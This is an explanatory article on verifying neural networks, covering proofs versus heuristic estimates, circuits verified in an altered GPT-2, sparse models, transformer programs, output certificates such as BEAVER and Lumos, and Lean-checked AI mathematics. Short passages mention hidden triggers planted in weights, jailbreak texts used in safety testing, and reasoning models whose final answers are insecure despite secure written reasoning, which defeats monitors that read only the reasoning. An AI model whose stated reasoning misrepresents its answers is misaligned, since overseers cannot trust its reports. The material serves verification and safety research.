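Suppose a model makes a serious mistake only when two of its components fail together, and each fails on 1% of inputs. A proof that uses only these facts can show only that the rate of serious mistakes is at most 1%. A heuristic explanation treats the two failures as independent and estimates a rate of 0.01%. If the same inputs break both components, the true rate is 1%, a hundred times the estimate. The lower bounds in Gross's proofs can be far below the model's true accuracy, but they can't exceed it.

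The theorem about random networks doesn't restore that protection, because it limits only the average error over random choices of weights, and the estimate for one particular network could be much further off. Researchers can catch a large error by sampling when the quantity is easy to sample, and Wu's team compared their estimates of average outputs with about 17 billion samples. If an event is too rare to sample, they may have nothing to compare the estimate with.

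An estimate also requires more trust in whoever produced the model than a proof does. Anyone with the weights can rerun $C$ and get the same guarantee, even if the developer hid something in them. A heuristic explanation doesn't account for a hidden trigger until somebody points it out. ARC therefore expects that it will need to build explanations alongside training, and Wu's team state their general conjecture only for people who have a record of how the weights were produced, which outside researchers who download a finished model usually lack.

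## Changing a model so that its circuits can be verified

Heuristic estimates work on trained models without changing them, but lack the guarantee of a proof. To keep that guarantee, a researcher can instead change the model by removing the operations that solvers handle badly. Each removal makes the proof easier, but the proof then applies only to the altered model. Somani's preprint on quote closing, in its version of 28 July 2026, takes this approach and reports its failures in detail.

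### Four alterations and their cost

Somani trained versions of GPT-2 small in which sparsemax replaces softmax. Both functions turn attention scores $s$ into weights that add up to one, but sparsemax picks the weights that lie closest to the scores:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - s\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with } p_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \textstyle\sum_i p_i = 1$$

Sparsemax gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for scores of 1 and 0.6. For scores of 2 and 0.5, it gives exactly 1 and 0, where softmax would give about 0.82 and 0.18. Sparsemax is piecewise linear and has no exponentials, so a solver can split the problem into cases in which the weights are linear in the scores.

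The MLPs use LeakyReLU instead of GELU, which is a smooth curve. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant, so the solver has two linear cases per neuron.

Normalization was harder to replace. Somani first tried BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute he designed, but it raised the loss by 0.184 even when it was the only change. Removing normalization worked much better. He continued training the sparsemax model while replacing its 25 normalization steps, one after another, with scaling by fixed numbers, which he then merged into the neighbouring weights.

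Even after these changes, an attention score is the product of a query and a key that both depend on the input. Somani therefore replaced selected heads with program heads, whose attention follows a short rule about token identities and positions. A rule might be "attend to the most recent opening quote". For any given prompt, the rule fixes the attention weights, so the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

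The table shows how each change affected the loss on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. An unaltered model that Somani trained in the same way had a loss of 3.134.

| Alteration | What it removes from the solver's problem | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax for softmax | Exponentials | +0.0633 |
| LeakyReLU for GELU | Smooth curves in the MLPs | −0.0004 |
| No normalization | Square roots and division | +0.0087 |
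| Program heads for quote closing | Products of queries and keys in the circuit | about +0.036 |

Together, the changes raise the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by about 11%, mostly because of sparsemax. Somani didn't test the final model on a broad set of other tasks, so it's uncertain how much the changes reduce its abilities.

### Trials on a small model

Somani first tried the method on his toy model, which has about 8,000 parameters. He verified functional equivalence, invariance, edge necessity and robustness for both the quote circuit and the bracket circuit.

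That model still used BandNorm, which explains why the robustness check returned "unknown" after Somani retrained it. The verifier identifies which linear piece of BandNorm an input falls in and proves the claim inside that piece. If a disturbance could push the input into a neighbouring piece, the verifier can't complete the proof. This happened for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even at a tolerance of 0.001, although he found no disturbance that changed a decision. A version without normalization has no such pieces, and it passed at every tolerance he tried, up to 0.01.

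The alterations also shrank the solver's formulas. With BandNorm, the quote circuit needed about 113,000 assertions per edge. Removing normalization cut this to 66,000, and a circuit with program heads needed 31,000.

After inserting the programs, Somani retrained the model to restore its behaviour, but it learned to give the right answers without using them. He then changed the training objective so that removing any one program head would hurt performance, but the computation moved to a later head. He had to replace that head as well, and train the model so that removing the heads, either singly or together, would hurt performance. The circuits with program heads passed all four checks only after these changes.

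### The search for an exact circuit at GPT-2 scale

In the GPT-2-sized model, Somani began by looking for circuits that were already there. He chose each circuit on one set of prompts and tested it once on new ones. When a circuit failed, he added the test prompts to the development set and started again with fresh ones:

| Round | Development prompts | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
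|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The perfect bracket circuit in round C has 340 edges and keeps all 144 attention heads, so it explains very little. The quote circuit has 17 edges but fails on one prompt. Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so the complexity of the algorithm can't easily explain the difference in size. Somani attributes it to how the model happens to spread the two behaviours over its components.

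He then gave up on new prompts for quote closing and defined the domain as all 1,280 prompts from round C. His starting circuit used two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (the numbers give the layer and the head), and he replaced both with programs.

Retraining the whole model failed again. Two attempts of 10,000 steps didn't reach exact agreement. After a bug fix and more supervision, the model got every prompt right, but removing both program heads didn't change its decisions.

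To find out whether retraining had created this bypass, Somani removed the two original heads from the model without programs. It still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. The bypass therefore existed before retraining, which only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

His solution was to freeze every parameter outside the program heads and train only the matrices those heads use to read and write values. Removing the program heads then removes every parameter trained in this step and leaves exactly the network from before it. Training therefore can't build a new bypass or extend the old one. Under this constraint, both the circuit and the full model got all 1,280 prompts right.

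The old backup route is still there, and removing both program heads from the full model still leaves 1,256 correct decisions. Somani had planned to require that each program head be necessary by itself, but he dropped this condition because head 9.0 turned out to be redundant. A final search removed it, leaving a circuit with three edges:

$$\text{embedding} \to \text{first MLP} \to \text{program head 7.11} \to \text{logits}$$

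### Deriving the certified radius

The verifier established all four properties for this circuit in 66.61 seconds. It takes one prompt at a time and uses exact fractions to determine whether each LeakyReLU neuron's input is positive or negative. The program fixes the attention weights, so everything else is linear, and the circuit reduces to two exact logits.

For robustness, the verifier computes the largest disturbance that each decision can withstand. Moving every coordinate of the final residual vector by up to $\epsilon$ can shrink the gap between the chosen mark $y$ and a competitor $t$ by at most $\epsilon$ times $\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$, the L1 distance between their output vectors. Setting the remaining gap to zero and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the certified radius:

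$$\rho(x) = \min_{t \ne y}\ \frac{\ell_y - \ell_t}{\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1}$$

For example, let the gap be 0.12 and let $u_y - u_t = (3, -2, 0, 1)$. The L1 distance is 6, so the radius is $0.12/6 = 0.02$. The disturbance $(-0.02,\ 0.02,\ 0,\ -0.02)$ lowers the gap by $0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12$, which produces a tie. No smaller disturbance can change the decision.

Over the 1,280 prompts, the radius ranges from 0.0151 to 0.0364, with a median of 0.0226. There are only two candidate marks, so the L1 distance is the same for every prompt, and the radii differ only because the logit gaps differ.

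### What the solver adds to enumeration

Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would determine whether functional equivalence and invariance hold. Another 3,840 runs, with each of the three edges removed in turn, would do the same for edge necessity. No number of runs could establish robustness, but checking it takes only one division per prompt. Somani reports that the solver spent no measurable time searching. In this final result, the gain over ordinary testing comes from exact arithmetic and the formula.

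A solver is more useful when a rule describes the domain, or when an explanation must hold for inputs beyond the available examples. In a separate experiment, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate a quote circuit from Gao and colleagues' work, then proposed a short program that matched every example in the dataset. The solver found a three-symbol input, a double quote between two exclamation marks, on which the program and the network disagreed. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the network agreed on every input in a bounded domain.

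All of these results come from one independent researcher's preprint, although he has released the code and a record for every prompt. The verified circuit is also more complex than "three edges" suggests. With GPT-2 small's standard dimensions, the first MLP alone has about 4.7 million weights, and the proof treats it as one component without showing how its neurons recognize a quote.

### Training with most weights at zero

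Gao's quote circuit is much finer-grained, since each of its nine edges is a single weight. To get such circuits, the OpenAI team changes how the model is trained. After each update, the algorithm sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and it gradually keeps fewer of them as training goes on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The team then removes as many nodes as it can, by freezing each at its average value, while keeping the loss on a task at 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right completion a probability of about 86%, a looser standard than Somani's exact agreement. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit, so a person could inspect them all. The corresponding number for the circuit that counts nested lists is 283.

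Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and the team has had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but one they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

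The circuits may also be cleaner than the computation they represent. An Anthropic fellow's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But it also applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original model.

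In another test, pruning used only sentences in which two people had opposite genders. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability because they had learned to base the pronoun on the wrong person. These experiments and Somani's circuits replace removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao's team used averages, which the fellow thinks may be more faithful.

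### Training a transformer that is already a program

An older approach constrains the model so tightly that the trained model is a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), the residual stream consists of separate named variables. Each attention head reads particular variables, applies a yes-or-no matching rule, and writes its result to a new variable. Each MLP is a lookup table. Gradient descent can't train yes-or-no choices directly, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually narrows each one to a single option.

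The learned programs scored above 99% on five of seven small algorithmic tasks, but they were longer than necessary. A program for sorting up to eight symbols was about 300 lines long. The best model for that task used three layers with eight heads each, whereas a known handwritten solution needs two layers and one head. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

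Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, used an SMT solver to look for mistakes in such programs. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, had answered every test example correctly, but the solver found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because no training example had needed a seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

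Enumeration sometimes worked better than the solver here. For a related counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and hadn't finished after eight hours on length eight. Lee's team then ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight.

Readable code also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. The team's programs for ranking symbols by frequency have more than 2,000 lines, and the team could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. Sharpening the choices can make a model much less accurate. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

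### Whether the altered model explains the original

Friedman's programs do not describe any existing transformer. Somani's model is closer to an ordinary one, but he explicitly does not claim that the original attention heads follow his program. Even for the altered model, the proof covers only what the circuit does when everything else contributes zero, and the full model has another route that handles 98% of the prompts.

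To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote after a double-quoted string. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges therefore find directions that matter in the dense model, but the experiments don't show that the dense model computes them through the same connections as the sparse model.

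Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once, and then trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A dense network can therefore closely copy a readable computation and still have unreadable neurons, so failing to find a small circuit in a dense model doesn't prove that its behaviour has no simple description.

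But similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar circuits either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The circuits they extracted from a dense model and from one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than chance. The overlap looked much higher when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads, but it dropped sharply when they broke ties at random. Two models can run the same algorithm on different components, so low overlap doesn't settle whether the mechanisms differ. Still, an explanation of the sparse model needs new tests on the original model before anyone applies it there.

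If a developer deployed the altered model, the proof would apply to the model people use. In Somani's case, that would mean accepting 11% higher perplexity in return for a guarantee that covers one circuit, one choice between two tokens and 1,280 prompts.

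## Checking a large model's outputs instead of its internals

Somani could verify a circuit in a GPT-2-sized model only after replacing the model's attention function and removing its normalization. Many of the models people use are hundreds of times larger. Some researchers conclude that formal methods should check a model's outputs instead of its weights.

### The case for working on outputs

Guy Van den Broeck, who has spent more than a decade combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, presented a version of this idea in a 2026 keynote at TACAS, one of the main formal-methods conferences. He told Polgreen that his group intercepts a language model at every token and works out how likely each choice is to lead to an output that meets a formal requirement. This requires only the network's probabilities, not a theory of its weights. He advises formal-methods researchers to "keep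 the logic simple", because even a small rule can help. For example, a model that learns house prices from data alone may give a bigger house a lower price than an otherwise identical smaller one. Ruling this out makes its predictions more accurate.

Hatfield-Dodds, who calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", has long taken a similar approach to ordinary software. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that searches at random for inputs on which a program breaks a stated property. It tests the running program and needs no full specification.

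A parser takes the same time to check a line of Python whether the model that wrote it has 8,000 parameters or a trillion. The same parser still works after the developer replaces the model, whereas Somani's proof applies to one set of weights. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing how somebody found the factors. But checking outputs requires a rule that separates good ones from bad ones, and nobody has an exact rule for properties like harmlessness.

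### Statistical certificates

The simplest guarantees about outputs come from sampling. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, samples one response to each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998$$

If a tester checks 3,000 samples and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. A model that fails at that rate will still fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10 million would take about 30 million clean samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, which gives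 a bound of about 0.12% for the same 3,000 samples.

Even a correctly calculated bound covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose the model fails on 2% of questions about medical doses and on nothing else, and these questions make up 1% of the test prompts. The overall failure rate is then 0.02%, and the tester has a 55% chance of seeing no failures. If hospitals adopt the same model and half of all prompts are now about doses, the failure rate rises to 1%, which is ten times the certified limit.

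Changing how the model samples can have the same effect. Nazeri's team sampled responses to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. They found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Testers can also get a misleading certificate by trying many configurations and keeping one that passes. If 20 unsafe configurations each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies language models that run behind safety filters, deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the configurations. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns of another source of error, that its certificates inherit any biases of the people who labelled the calibration data.

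Published certificates for language models often give wide bounds. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe response to ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training. On average, the bounds run from 39% to 90% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 52% to 76% for Qwen3-4B. For seven of the prompts, Qwen's upper bound is 100%, so the certificate can't rule out that every response is safe. For the other three it is 21%, so most of the responses are unsafe.

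A certificate of this kind measures how often a model fails but doesn't explain why it fails. It may not help anyone find the failures either, since a tester with 3,000 clean samples hasn't seen any.

### Bounds from the tree of possible responses

A model's token probabilities can be used to bound the probability that its response to a single prompt satisfies a given property, without relying on random sampling. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch is a token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores this tree one prefix at a time, running the network once for each. An oracle, which can be any deterministic program, decides whether each complete response satisfies the property. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses found so far that satisfy it, and the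 upper bound is one minus the total probability of those found to violate it.

Suppose a model completes `print("hello` with exactly two tokens, and the property is that neither token is a single quote. The first token is `"` with probability 0.90, `'` with 0.07 and `!` with 0.03:

| Run | Prefix and next tokens | Satisfying | Violating | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
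| 2 | `"`, then `)` 0.98 or `'` 0.02 | 0.882 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.882 to 0.982 |
| 3 | `'`, then anything | 0.882 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.882 to 0.912 |
| 4 | `!`, then `"` 0.90 or `'` 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | exactly 0.909 |

A proof that the right mark has the highest logit would miss the 9.1% of responses that contain the wrong one. Wadhwa's team call a prompt safe if the model satisfies the property with at least 90% probability, and risky otherwise. This prompt is undecided after three runs, and the fourth shows that it is safe. BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved prefix. The team proved that no verifier exploring the tree this way can resolve every prefix above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

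With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{150}$ possible responses of 32 tokens. The method can still work because each response has only one prefix of each length. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length therefore add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001.

The team tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. For toxic language, BEAVER showed that Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, using about 511 runs of the network per prompt. A method that also gives guaranteed bounds but finds responses by random sampling showed that the model was risky on only 34 prompts, using about 2,328 runs per prompt. The difference was smaller for insecure code, where BEAVER identified 155 risky prompts and the sampling method identified 130.

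Ordinary statistical sampling would often do almost as well on such prompts. If seven of ten sampled responses are toxic, the true rate is almost certainly above 10%, because a rate of 10% would produce seven or more only about once in 100,000 tries. Ten samples of 32 tokens need at most 320 runs of the model. BEAVER has two advantages over sampling: its bounds are certain, and it can find violations too rare to appear in a sample.

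Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree for harmful responses, guided by a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless text. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harm but still gives a valid lower bound on it, just as Gross's bounds hold even if the mechanism behind them is wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues point out, however, that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

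*BEAVER* also combines its bounds with sampling to cover a distribution of prompts, in which each request comes with instructions designed to provoke a violation. With 95% confidence, every model was risky on at least 42% of the privacy prompts, meaning that it would reveal an email address from a leaked collection more than one time in ten. For insecure code, the figure was at least 27% for every model. For toxic language, it ranged from at least 14% for Qwen3-4B to at least 83 to 90% for three of the others. (The introduction gives the 42% figure for all three tasks, but the results support it only for privacy.)

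In another experiment, Wadhwa's team tested whether the answers of two reasoning models followed from their written reasoning. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of some code, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would miss these risks.

Long responses are the main obstacle. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, no prefix longer than 65 tokens has a probability above 0.001. If every response is longer than 65 tokens and the oracle can't evaluate unfinished text, BEAVER stops with bounds of 0 and 1. The responses in these experiments had at most 32 tokens. The bounds also apply only to sampling at temperature 1, and the method doesn't work through an interface that hides the token probabilities.

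*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) bounds the probability of off-topic responses by comparing the model with a second one that writes only about the permitted subject. If the main model's probability for any response is at most 1,000 times the second model's, then an off-topic response with a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the second model has a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ under the main model.

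Exploring the tree produces actual violations and their probabilities, which is more informative than a failure rate. But it doesn't reveal which computation made a violation likely, because it takes the network's probabilities as given. Each new prompt also requires a new tree.

### Constrained generation

Developers can also prevent violations instead of measuring them. The usual method, masking, sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the others. For example, a mask based on Python's grammar can stop a model from ending its response while a string is still open. Suppose the model makes a rare mistake and writes `print("hello')`. The single quote doesn't close the string, so the mask forces the model to continue, and it may end up with `print("hello')")`. This is valid Python, but it prints `hello')` instead of `hello`.

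Van den Broeck compares masking to slamming on the brakes just before driving off a cliff. If the rule is that a sentence must end with "TACAS", nearly every first word is allowed, so the model gets no guidance until the end. The result may be a sentence like the one about kangaroos in the title of Polgreen's article. His group instead uses Bayes' rule to weight each token $t$ by the chance that it will lead to the goal:

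$$P(t \mid \text{goal}) \propto P(t)\,P(\text{goal} \mid t)$$

Suppose the model starts with "The" 90% of the time and "Researchers" 10% of the time, and the sentence then ends with "TACAS" in 0.1% and 5% of cases, respectively. The products are 0.0009 and 0.005, so if the sentence must end with "TACAS", the model should start with "Researchers" about 85% of the time. A mask would leave the original 90% and 10% unchanged. $P(\text{goal} \mid t)$ is hard to estimate, because an exact value would require summing probabilities over every possible continuation. Van den Broeck says his group doubled the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter open model on robot-planning tasks.

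A mask protects only the people who keep it switched on, and Wadhwa's team notes that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its filters. The mask would enforce the same grammar on a network with random weights, so the guarantee comes entirely from the mask and doesn't help explain the trained network.

### What Lean can settle

Mathematics has an unusually strong output check. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a theorem and its proof are written as code, and a program checks that every step follows, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

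On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as about a third.

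One day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. A complete Lean proof can't contain a mistake like this, because the step would fail the check. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

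A Lean proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. If someone accidentally writes conditions that contradict each other, such as requiring a whole number to be both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, so a person still has to read the definitions and assumptions. The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes one that made a bogus proof of that theorem appear as checked in Lean 4.33.1.

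Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found only seven notable, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

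A checked proof also doesn't explain why the model found it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results, but written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. We also can't tell from a proof how the model will do on the next problem. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would at least let others estimate its success rate and look for patterns in its failures. Willison (2026) noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems for under $2,000 each without saying how many other attempts had failed.

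### What cheaper proofs leave to do

Unlike SMT solvers, interactive tools such as Lean can express almost any mathematics, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls them "notoriously difficult to use". The mathematician Thomas Hales, for example, took from 2003 to 2014 to formalize his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*.

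AI has greatly reduced the effort this takes. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the result contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same work, confirmed that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic could do the same formalization in 30 hours. By then, the startup Axiom Math had also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is tens of thousands of pages long, and had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

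Quick formalization isn't always reliable. Quanta also describes a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks but was full of errors. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement means the same thing. This is easy to get wrong, as the misprinted programs in Jiang's report showed.

Proofs that take less work could still help researchers who study neural networks. If short proofs exist, an AI system might find more improvements like Gross's mean+diff trick, or ways to put tighter bounds on the errors that build up from layer to layer.

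A proof can also show that something is true without explaining why. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its Fermat proof is machine-written and not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, Lean's main library. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. An AI system could one day write an equally long proof that a network always closes quotes correctly, and people who read the proof might still not know how the network does it.
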